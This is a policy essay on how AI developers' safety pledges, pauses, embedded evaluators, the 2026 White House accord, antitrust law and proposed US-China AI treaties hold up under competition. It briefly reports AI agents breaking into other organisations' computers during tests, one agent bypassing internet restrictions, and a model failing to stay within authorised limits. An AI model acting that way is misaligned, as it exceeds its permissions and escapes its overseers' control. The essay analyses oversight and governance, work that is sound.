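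Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the pledge in its original 2023 policy to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argues in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the result could be "a world that is less safe". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping training "wouldn't actually help anyone".

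A clause that releases a company from its promise to pause if rivals keep going changes what the company does only if breaking the promise would hurt it more than pausing alone. Suppose a company would lose 30 by pausing alone, 5 by pausing along with its rivals, and 10 in lost trust by breaking its word. It will pause if its rivals do and continue if they don't, with or without the clause, which only spares it the embarrassment of a broken promise. But if it would lose 40 by breaking its word, an unconditional promise would make it pause alone, and the clause would free it to continue. Anthropic's change therefore mattered only if customers, employees and investors would have punished a broken pledge severely. Few outsiders can judge whether they would have, and Anthropic removed the pledge before it was tested.

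Critics replied that the pledge was meant for the very situation in which Anthropic gave it up. If a company will pause only when it is comfortably ahead, its promise doesn't apply when the race is close, and the company alone judges how far ahead it is. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, told Time that without fixed thresholds the danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that set off an alarm. A clause like OpenAI's has another weakness. If several companies have similar clauses, a release by the least careful developer could loosen the promises of all the others.

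Anthropic's argument is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. If nobody expects a company to keep a pledge, the pledge gives its rivals no reason to slow down, and a company that quit the race would lose its influence over how others build AI. But any company could use the same reasoning to excuse itself from almost any safeguard, unless outsiders can check its claim that a rival left it no choice.

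### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped some of their work between July and September 2026, which few people would have predicted in February. The first pauses followed the discovery that AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests.

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In this kind of training, a model learns from rewards, and OpenAI was using it to prepare the models for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Six days later, it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

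On 31 August, Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with access to tools, as the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says it did so because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

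A shared commitment is a poor explanation for the pauses of July and August. The companies' calls to slow down together and their agreement with the White House came later, in September. The Seoul commitments were already two years old, and neither company is known to have made its pause depend on the other's. Anthropic paused six months after dropping its pledge to do so, so the pledge can't have been necessary, at least for a partial halt of a few weeks. Similarly, Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security, though he also said the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

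OpenAI's own framework may have had some influence on its conduct. On 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's "critical" level for hacking, and it paused any internal work on the model that was not under stronger controls. OpenAI adopted the first version in December 2023, before the Seoul summit, so it would probably have had these rules without any joint promise.

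The companies' findings, and the fear of being blamed for them, better explain the pauses. A business that buys an AI agent does not want it to exceed its instructions, so much of what made GPT-6.1 Astra unsafe also made it a worse product. If OpenAI had released it after such a test and it had then done damage, the company would have been in a very weak position in court. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, was already investigating AI developers, and a senator had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. In November California sued the company. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit came too late to have caused the pauses, but OpenAI's lawyers could have anticipated something like it.

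A joint promise is harder to rule out as a cause of OpenAI's decisions in late September. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly agreed two weeks earlier that the industry needed to slow down, so carrying on as before would have looked hypocritical. But the new incident would have been a reason to stop even without his statement.

### Pacing the frontier

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for joint restraint on 12 September in an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators would work inside the companies, then the industry would coordinate its pace, and then governments would cooperate worldwide. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access", and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right".

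Evaluators quickly published their own conditions. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, called for evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company they examine, and no payment that depends on their findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedding evaluators might achieve little if they lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on decisions.

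The companies became more cautious once they had to write contracts. Amodei had called for evaluators to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* carried a Reuters report that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports.

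Anthropic then gave METR more freedom. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun work with employee-like access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's findings, and that METR may publicly challenge any redaction without revealing the redacted content. Anthropic's other arrangements are weaker. Its first embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the two companies already ran a joint business group. The open letter had advised against such relationships.

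OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) named four evaluators on 16 November. The table compares their terms with those of two evaluators at Anthropic.

| Evaluator and company | What it can examine | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions |
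| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably its monitoring systems | Its findings, after redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | For four months, six people see selected models and records and talk to approved staff | Two reports, after redactions |
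| Transluce at OpenAI | For six weeks, OpenAI's own tests of whether models deceive or cheat | Its findings, after redactions |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI's terms are hard to reconcile with Altman's promise. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of OpenAI's evaluators can read the company's internal messages, and that Apollo Research must tell OpenAI before any serious conversation with an unapproved employee who contacts it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also criticised the company for setting different terms for each evaluator. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise "an awkward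 overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. The terms also give evaluators some protection. OpenAI may not remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may publicly explain the limits of its work, a right that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls essential. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something Apollo learned from an employee, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

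Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reasonably welcomes OpenAI's decision to let in evaluators he considers well chosen, since nobody was forcing it to. But he does not accept that the company kept Altman's promise. Anthropic's example probably had some influence on OpenAI, since Altman made his pledge in response to Amodei's. Even so, OpenAI gave its evaluators less access than METR has at Anthropic, and no other company penalised it for falling short. Criticism came mainly from journalists, researchers and former employees.

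### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes much of the text. Each company promised "robust internal controls" to monitor its models and stop them from hacking or entering computer systems "in unintended ways". An internal team would check the controls, an independent outsider would assess them, and an independent committee of the board would receive the reports.

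Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method. Each company can therefore hire its own auditor, and two auditors could reach different conclusions about the same safeguards.

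The accord also gave OpenAI a much easier standard to meet than Altman's earlier pledge of employee-like access. It requires an outside assessment of a company's controls, which OpenAI's arrangements may well satisfy. When OpenAI introduced its evaluators in November, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge.

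A promise without a penalty can still create legal risk. The FTC can sue a company for deceiving its customers, and it has often done so when companies broke their own privacy policies. A company that told customers it had the controls in the accord but never set them up could face a similar case. This risk would be a disadvantage of joining, since a company that stayed out would have made no such claim. But the risk may be small, because words such as "robust" make a false claim difficult to prove, and the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead Trump's new Super Intelligence Force, whose task is to keep America ahead.

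By December the companies had deadlines but few results. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that officials and the companies met on 3 December and agreed that, by the end of the year, each company would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will set up its controls. By 31 January 2027, minimum internal standards are due and the companies "will aim to" have a board committee meet to review their compliance. The White House announced no consequence for missing a deadline.

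### Antitrust law and joint pauses

Antitrust law is an obstacle to Amodei's second step, coordination between companies, but not to the first. An American company may pause on its own, but the Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to delay new models looks similar to a cartel's agreement to cut production. Private plaintiffs who win such a case can collect three times their losses.

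Good intentions are a weak defence against antitrust charges. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that the law does not let competitors decide that competition itself is dangerous. A president's approval may not help either. In 1940 the Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had propped up petrol prices, despite their claim that federal officials had encouraged them.

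In the earlier example, a company would lose 5 from a joint pause, less than the 10 it would lose by breaking its promise. If it also expected to lose 20 in antitrust suits, its loss from the pause would rise to 25, and it would no longer take part. By late October, plaintiffs had already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The law firm adds that the accord's plan for regular meetings to set standards may raise similar concerns.

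Companies can still usually share test methods and warnings about dangerous behaviour, provided they don't use the meetings to settle release dates or prices. They can jointly ask Congress to require a pause. Each can also stop for its own reasons and hope the others follow. A public offer to pause if competitors do the same is riskier, because the FTC has brought cases over invitations to collude that nobody accepted. Antitrust law thus makes it safer for companies to act separately, as they did in August when each reacted to its own problems, than to coordinate restraint so that a careful company doesn't lose ground.

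Antitrust law is also a convenient excuse. A company that wanted a joint pause could ask the Justice Department whether it would object to a particular plan, or lobby for an exemption. A law requiring every developer to stop at the same threshold would avoid the problem, because the companies would be obeying the state rather than making an agreement with each other.

### What state laws add

California has made one kind of promise legally binding. Since January 2026, its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. A company with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in less than half an hour, so the fine matters less than the evidence and publicity a case would produce.

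The California law enforces each framework as the company wrote it. If a framework lets a company relax its safeguards when a rival does, the company can do so without breaking its promise or the law. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was in force when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause and did not prevent the change. The law does make it harder for a company to publish an ambitious policy and then ignore it.

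Newer state laws cover the auditing of AI companies. Crowell & Moring report that Illinois requires safety audits and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. Under the White House accord, a company can choose a friendly auditor, and nobody has to certify that the auditor is competent. California's process could reduce that problem, depending on how strict the state is and who pays the auditors. Companies must obey these laws whether or not they signed the accord, so the expense of complying, like that of complying with the EU's AI Act, is not a cost of joining the accord.

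The state laws may not last in their present form. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Congress has been considering the FRONTIER Act, which would cover internal risk management, corporate governance and third-party evaluation nationwide. New York's RAISE Act, which requires large developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

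## Whether a treaty limiting frontier AI could hold the United States and China

A developer that obeys every safety law in California can still lose ground to one in China, and a careful Chinese developer can lose ground to an American one. Some researchers have therefore drafted treaties under which both governments would limit frontier AI. Neither government has adopted one, and the dialogue they began in 2026 doesn't restrict what either may build. But the drafts are detailed enough for us to work out what each side could gain by cheating and how soon the other might find out.

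### A draft agreement to halt superintelligence

One of the fullest drafts of such a treaty comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that expects superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt to work towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues admit that neither the United States nor China was worried enough in 2025 to sign.

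An Executive Council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement. A technical body would handle daily work, and either country could veto its decisions.

The main limits apply to training, which the draft measures in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. The ban would rule out training models that already seemed ordinary in 2025. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released that January, took about four times the 10²⁴ limit to train. Companies could keep running their existing models but could not retrain them heavily.

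Governments would have 120 days to declare every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a cluster below the limit would be too slow to matter. The agreement would also restrict research into better training methods and better chips, because either would let a small cluster do the work of a large one.

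Scher and colleagues propose to detect cheating through inspections of declared sites, satellites, spying, interviews with researchers, and asylum for whistleblowers. A member could also request a challenge inspection of a suspicious site, which the host would have to open within 24 hours. But the Executive Council would first have to agree by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the model for this part of the draft, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. A refusal would arouse suspicion, but a government usually needs more than that to persuade its allies or its legislature to support a response.

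The response to a breach could start with sanctions and end with sabotage or air strikes on data centres, which the other members would promise not to treat as aggression. That threat is believable against a small state. Scher and colleagues cite the 2025 bombing of Iran's nuclear sites as one precedent, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. If the United States bombed a data centre in China, it could not rely on Beijing to keep its promise.

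If the United States or China broke the treaty, the main penalty would be that the other started training again. Only a member can be penalized this way, because a country outside the treaty was never promised that the other side would hold back.

### Reputation and the right to leave

Finke considers a similar agreement among China and the members of NATO, and assumes that no state can switch off another's chips. Great powers that broke the agreement would then face only minor material penalties, and they would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

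That is a weak basis for a treaty about a technology that both governments expect to determine which of them is stronger. Schmidt's study of treaty withdrawals found that they did only modest damage to later cooperation. Finke adds that a good reputation is worth most if states with advanced AI still gain from trading with states that lack it, and nobody can yet know whether they will.

Finke derives the four-month notice period from the time it takes to build a data centre. In his scenario, a country outside the treaty, previously far behind, obtains enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre to house them. Members need to be free to respond by the time it opens. The fastest construction plan for a very large data centre allows 12 months, but one company has already completed a frontier facility in about four. If members had to give 12 months' notice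 and the outsider built in four, they would still be bound for eight months after it began training. The reasoning holds only if members can neither foresee such a project nor cut off its chips.

Scher and colleagues prefer a 12-month withdrawal period, during which the departing state would have to give up or destroy its large clusters. This would remove almost every reason to leave lawfully, so a government set on racing would have to defy the exit terms or cheat in secret. Secrecy has the great advantage that the rival would get no warning until somebody found the hidden training programme, whereas an open departure would alert it months ahead.

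### When a secret lead pays

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, offer a simple model of this choice. Two rivals each value a working agreement at 1. If one cheats and the other finds out, both race. The winner gets W, which is more than 1, and the loser gets nothing. There is also a risk, r, that the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with nothing. If p is the cheat's chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, cheating pays when

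W × (1 − r) × p > 1.

With W at 1.5 and r at 10 per cent, the side that cheats needs more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Aarne and Petrie think quick detection would usually keep the cheater's chance below that.

The speed of detection affects only p in this model, so we have to convert months of lead into a chance of winning. We assume that each side has a 50 per cent chance in an even race and that each month of lead adds 3 percentage points. The rate is invented, but any steady rate would produce the same pattern. If a state starts level and trains in secret for four months, it has a 62 per cent chance of winning when its rival resumes. If the agreement is worth 100 and victory 150, cheating is worth 150 × 0.9 × 0.62, or about 84, and the state does better to comply. After eight months its chance is 74 per cent, and cheating is worth about as much as complying.

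The table shows how many months a programme must stay hidden for cheating to be worthwhile. It uses Finke's figure of seven months for the American lead over China.

| Believed risk of catastrophe | Cheat starts 7 months ahead | Rivals start level | Cheat starts 7 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Pays at once | 7 months | 14 months |
| 10% | 1 month | 8 months | 15 months |
| 20% | 4 months | 11 months | 18 months |
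| 30% | 8 months | 15 months | 22 months |
| 40% | Never pays | Never pays | Never pays |

If the risk is above one in three, a government never gains by cheating, because even certain victory in the race would be worth less than the agreement. (Aarne and Petrie put this cut-off at 1/W, or 67 per cent here, but their formula gives 1 − 1/W.) Both governments have to believe the risk is that high, even if they are wrong. If Washington thinks the risk is 30 per cent and Beijing thinks it is 5 per cent, inspectors have to detect cheating quickly enough to deter Beijing.

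The leading country needs the least secrecy, so on these figures the United States would be harder to hold to a treaty than China. At a 5 per cent risk it would not even join, since an open race would be worth about 101 to it. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the country behind could offer concessions to make the agreement worth more to the leader.

The result also depends heavily on how much winning is worth. If it were worth 200, evenly matched rivals who saw a 10 per cent risk would cheat if they could hide it for two months. A reputation for cheating matters much less. If it lowered the cheat's payoff by 5, the eight months in the table would rise to just over nine.

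The example so far assumes that somebody eventually finds the programme. If nobody does, the cheat wins unless there is a catastrophe, so cheating is worth 135 if the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent. For level rivals who take four months to discover a programme when they discover it at all, complying is better only if the chance of discovery is above 68 per cent. If discovery takes two months, the threshold falls to 59 per cent.

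A government could hide a useful amount of computing power for that long. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find any data centre with 10,000 H100s or more. A site with 5,000 would need about $160 million worth of chips at 2025 prices. At the speed the draft assumes, those chips would exceed the permitted number of operations in under three days and reach a hundred times that number in about eight months. Police, sales records and whistleblowers might expose a smaller site, but the police won't help if their own government is cheating.

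### Soviet germs and Soviet missiles

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans germ weapons but gives nobody a right to inspect. A member that suspects another of breaking it can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet government had helped to draft the convention, yet it expanded its germ weapons programme behind a supposedly civilian pharmaceutical organisation called Biopreparat. The whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

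In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. The United States suspected the cause within a year, but Soviet officials blamed tainted meat and no inspector could visit the site. Much better evidence came in 1989, when a senior scientist from Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, defected to Britain. In 1992, seventeen years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the Soviet Union had violated it.

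Vaccine factories and weapons factories look much the same from above, as do data centres that run old models and those that train new ones. The importance of a single defector also supports the proposal to offer whistleblowers asylum. The Soviet Union could cheat at little risk partly because detection was slow, but also because the United States, which had given up germ weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, did not go back to them when it grew suspicious. Faster detection does little to deter cheating if the other side will not resume its own programme. In AI, both governments would probably resume development if they suspected cheating.

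The INF Treaty of 1987 had the inspections that the germ weapons convention lacked. The United States and the Soviet Union listed their missiles and bases, and inspectors watched the destruction of nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991. American inspectors lived beside a missile factory in Votkinsk and checked what left it, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Each side could also visit listed sites at short notice, up to 20 times a year at first. Both governments accepted foreign inspectors at some of their most secret facilities, even though each expected the other to cheat.

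But these short-notice visits covered only listed sites. The United States had earlier asked for the right to inspect any site, but dropped the idea, partly because its own agencies and weapons makers did not want Soviet visitors. American AI companies and the Pentagon would probably object to Chinese inspectors too. INF inspections ended in 2001, so the United States had to rely on its own intelligence when it later accused Russia of cheating.

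A missile is also easier to recognise than a training run. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre without knowing what the chips are doing. Scher and colleagues would at first station inspectors at the machines, but would allow less intrusive checks at military and intelligence sites. That concession may be necessary to get either government to sign, but a government would be most likely to hide a forbidden programme at those sites.

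### Building the rules into the chips

Chips that report on their own use could reduce the time it takes to detect violations. Aarne and Petrie describe a small security processor, sealed in with each AI chip, that could prove what the chip had computed. In a stricter version, the processor would block forbidden training, and nobody could change its rules without digital signatures from several governments.

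Both sides would have to trust the design, and each would worry about secret weaknesses in the other's processor. One answer is to put a processor from each side in every device and lock the device if their results differ. Inspectors would also test finished chips at random. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips.

Aarne and Petrie think chips that only report forbidden work would probably make an agreement more stable than chips that refuse to do it. With reporting chips, a country that learned of a breach could respond the same day with its own unrestricted chips. With chips that enforced the rules, a country that found a way to unlock its own would have an advantage while its rival's remained locked. In the earlier example, evenly matched rivals who see a 10 per cent risk comply if they would discover a breach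 after four months. If the injured side then needed five more months to unlock its chips, the other side would have a nine-month lead, which would make cheating worthwhile.

If a reporting agreement broke down, both countries would have large numbers of chips ready for a sudden race. This makes a collapse more dangerous, but the danger also gives each side more reason not to cause one.

Scher and colleagues mention a harsher option, in which each country could permanently shut down the other's large clusters. A country would then gain almost nothing by openly breaking the treaty. But hospitals, banks and armies may come to rely on the same clusters, and neither government is likely to let a rival have the power to shut them down in a crisis. The technology is not ready either. Late in 2025, Scher and colleagues expected chip security that could withstand a hostile state to take another two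 to five years to develop.

### Paying the laggard in knowledge

Besides making threats, a leader can offer a rival technology in return for staying out of a race. In *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary working paper, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a leader that shares some discoveries with a laggard that agrees to stop its own research. Each discovery brings ordinary benefits and may lead to a breakthrough that gives one side a lasting advantage. Research can also cause accidents that hurt both sides. Under the deal, the leader passes on an older discovery whenever it makes a new one, so the gap between them stays the same. If either cheats, both go back to racing.

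Cash would not work as well as shared knowledge. The laggard could take a single large payment and keep racing, and a leader that paid in instalments would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its side of the bargain.

The deal can fail if the two countries are too close or too far apart in the race. In one high-stakes case that Stafford and Trager calculate, the deal works when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the laggard would rather race, and if it is three, the leader would rather keep everything. These numbers depend on the values Stafford and Trager chose, and nobody can convert a discovery into months of lead over China.

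In this model, the leader still reaches the breakthrough alone. China would have to accept permanent second place, which its government has shown no sign of doing, and a group like MIRI would regard the breakthrough itself as the danger. The bargain suits smaller countries better. It resembles the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offered civilian nuclear help to states that gave up the bomb. Stafford and Trager note that about 40 countries could build nuclear weapons and only nine have, though American protection of allies also helped keep that number low.

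Shared technology can still end up in a weapons programme. India made the plutonium for its first nuclear test, in 1974, in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Under an AI agreement, countries would therefore need to share finished products, such as medical models, more freely than the methods used to train them.

### The sceptics' case

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that rivals would use any limit on American AI to catch up, and that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations". Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect American courts and officials to enforce a treaty at home while the Chinese Communist Party prevents anyone from enforcing it in China. They also argue that a slower race would help China because it is behind in models and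 chips.

The example supports part of this. At a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and a seven-month lead, an open race is worth about 96 to the United States and 39 to China. If China drew level while the treaty was in force, a later race would be worth about 68 to each. The United States would have lost its best alternative to the treaty, and China would have much less to fear from its collapse.

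Whether China could catch up depends on the treaty's terms. A loose limit would let it train models as good as the American ones. The MIRI draft would bar anyone in China from training a model to match those that American companies were still running, and its ban on research into better chips would keep Chinese chipmakers behind too. China might therefore have more reason than the United States to reject the draft. But Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead, since a lead is worth less when nobody may extend it.

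A secret American programme would be harder to hide than a Chinese one, because journalists, courts and Congress can all expose it, and China has no equivalent. But American courts might not enforce the treaty, since the Supreme Court held in 2008 that some treaties have no force in domestic courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. Both countries have also defied international rulings, China over the South China Sea and the United States over its steel tariffs. Because China is less open, the United States has good reason to insist on inspections, as it would learn more from them than China would.

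On inspections, both pairs of sceptics have a serious objection. McBride and Thierer think monitors would need deep access to models, data and code, and that no government would grant it. Dodge and Hochberg call meaningful verification "almost impossible" against an adversary, since one model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon without any change that an inspector could see. (They disclose that Anthropic's Claude largely wrote the part of their article where this passage appears.)

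The second point is true of how people use a model, but the MIRI draft mainly limits training, which takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. The demand for access is harder to answer. Before any medium-sized run, a company would have to show all its training code and data to inspectors, some of whom would work for a rival government. Scher and colleagues also accept that it would become necessary to check how models are used if existing ones could do much of the research needed to build better ones. In August 2025 they thought models could not yet do this, but that becomes harder to assume with each new generation.

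### Chips, training costs and short leads

The best reason to think such a treaty could work is that few companies can make AI chips. In a post about countries that stay outside the agreement, MIRI points out that American companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most of these chips and that TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies, two South Korean and one American, dominate the supply of the fast memory the chips need. China is trying to develop each stage itself but is making slow progress.

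A coalition that included these countries could refuse to sell chips to non-members, ban imports of their AI services and punish anyone who helped a forbidden project. Members would get access to shared computing power. The Montreal Protocol similarly combined trade restrictions with aid, but it could work despite a few holdouts, while an AI treaty would fail if a single country built a dangerous superintelligence. MIRI also worries that a few researchers who moved abroad could help an outsider a great deal. Outsiders are well behind, however, and Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would need perhaps two years to catch up with them.

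The chip supply is a weaker check on the two great powers. If China broke the treaty, it would lose foreign chips, but the United States already restricts China's access to the best ones, so it has less to lose. If the United States broke the treaty, the Dutch, South Korean and Taiwanese governments would have to cut off a country they rely on for defence.

The limits would weaken over time as training came to require less computation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 10²² in a little over four years, and a company could then train it without telling anyone. Sixteen H100s would need two years to train that model today, but only about nine days four years from now.

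The treaty therefore depends on stopping research as well as training. Scher and colleagues count only about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies, so inspectors could interview many of them and track where they work. But a few people with ordinary computers can start developing a better training method. The transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, alone equalled about two years of normal progress.

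A treaty's prospects also depend on how far the United States leads China in AI. Late in 2025 Scher and colleagues put the lead at about six months, and in 2026 Finke put it at seven. With so short a lead, the United States could not pause alone for long, and both countries would need to discover any breach early. Whether the gap is growing or shrinking matters as much as its size. An American government that expects China to catch up has reason to sign while it still has a lead to bargain with, but one that expects to pull further ahead will want to wait.
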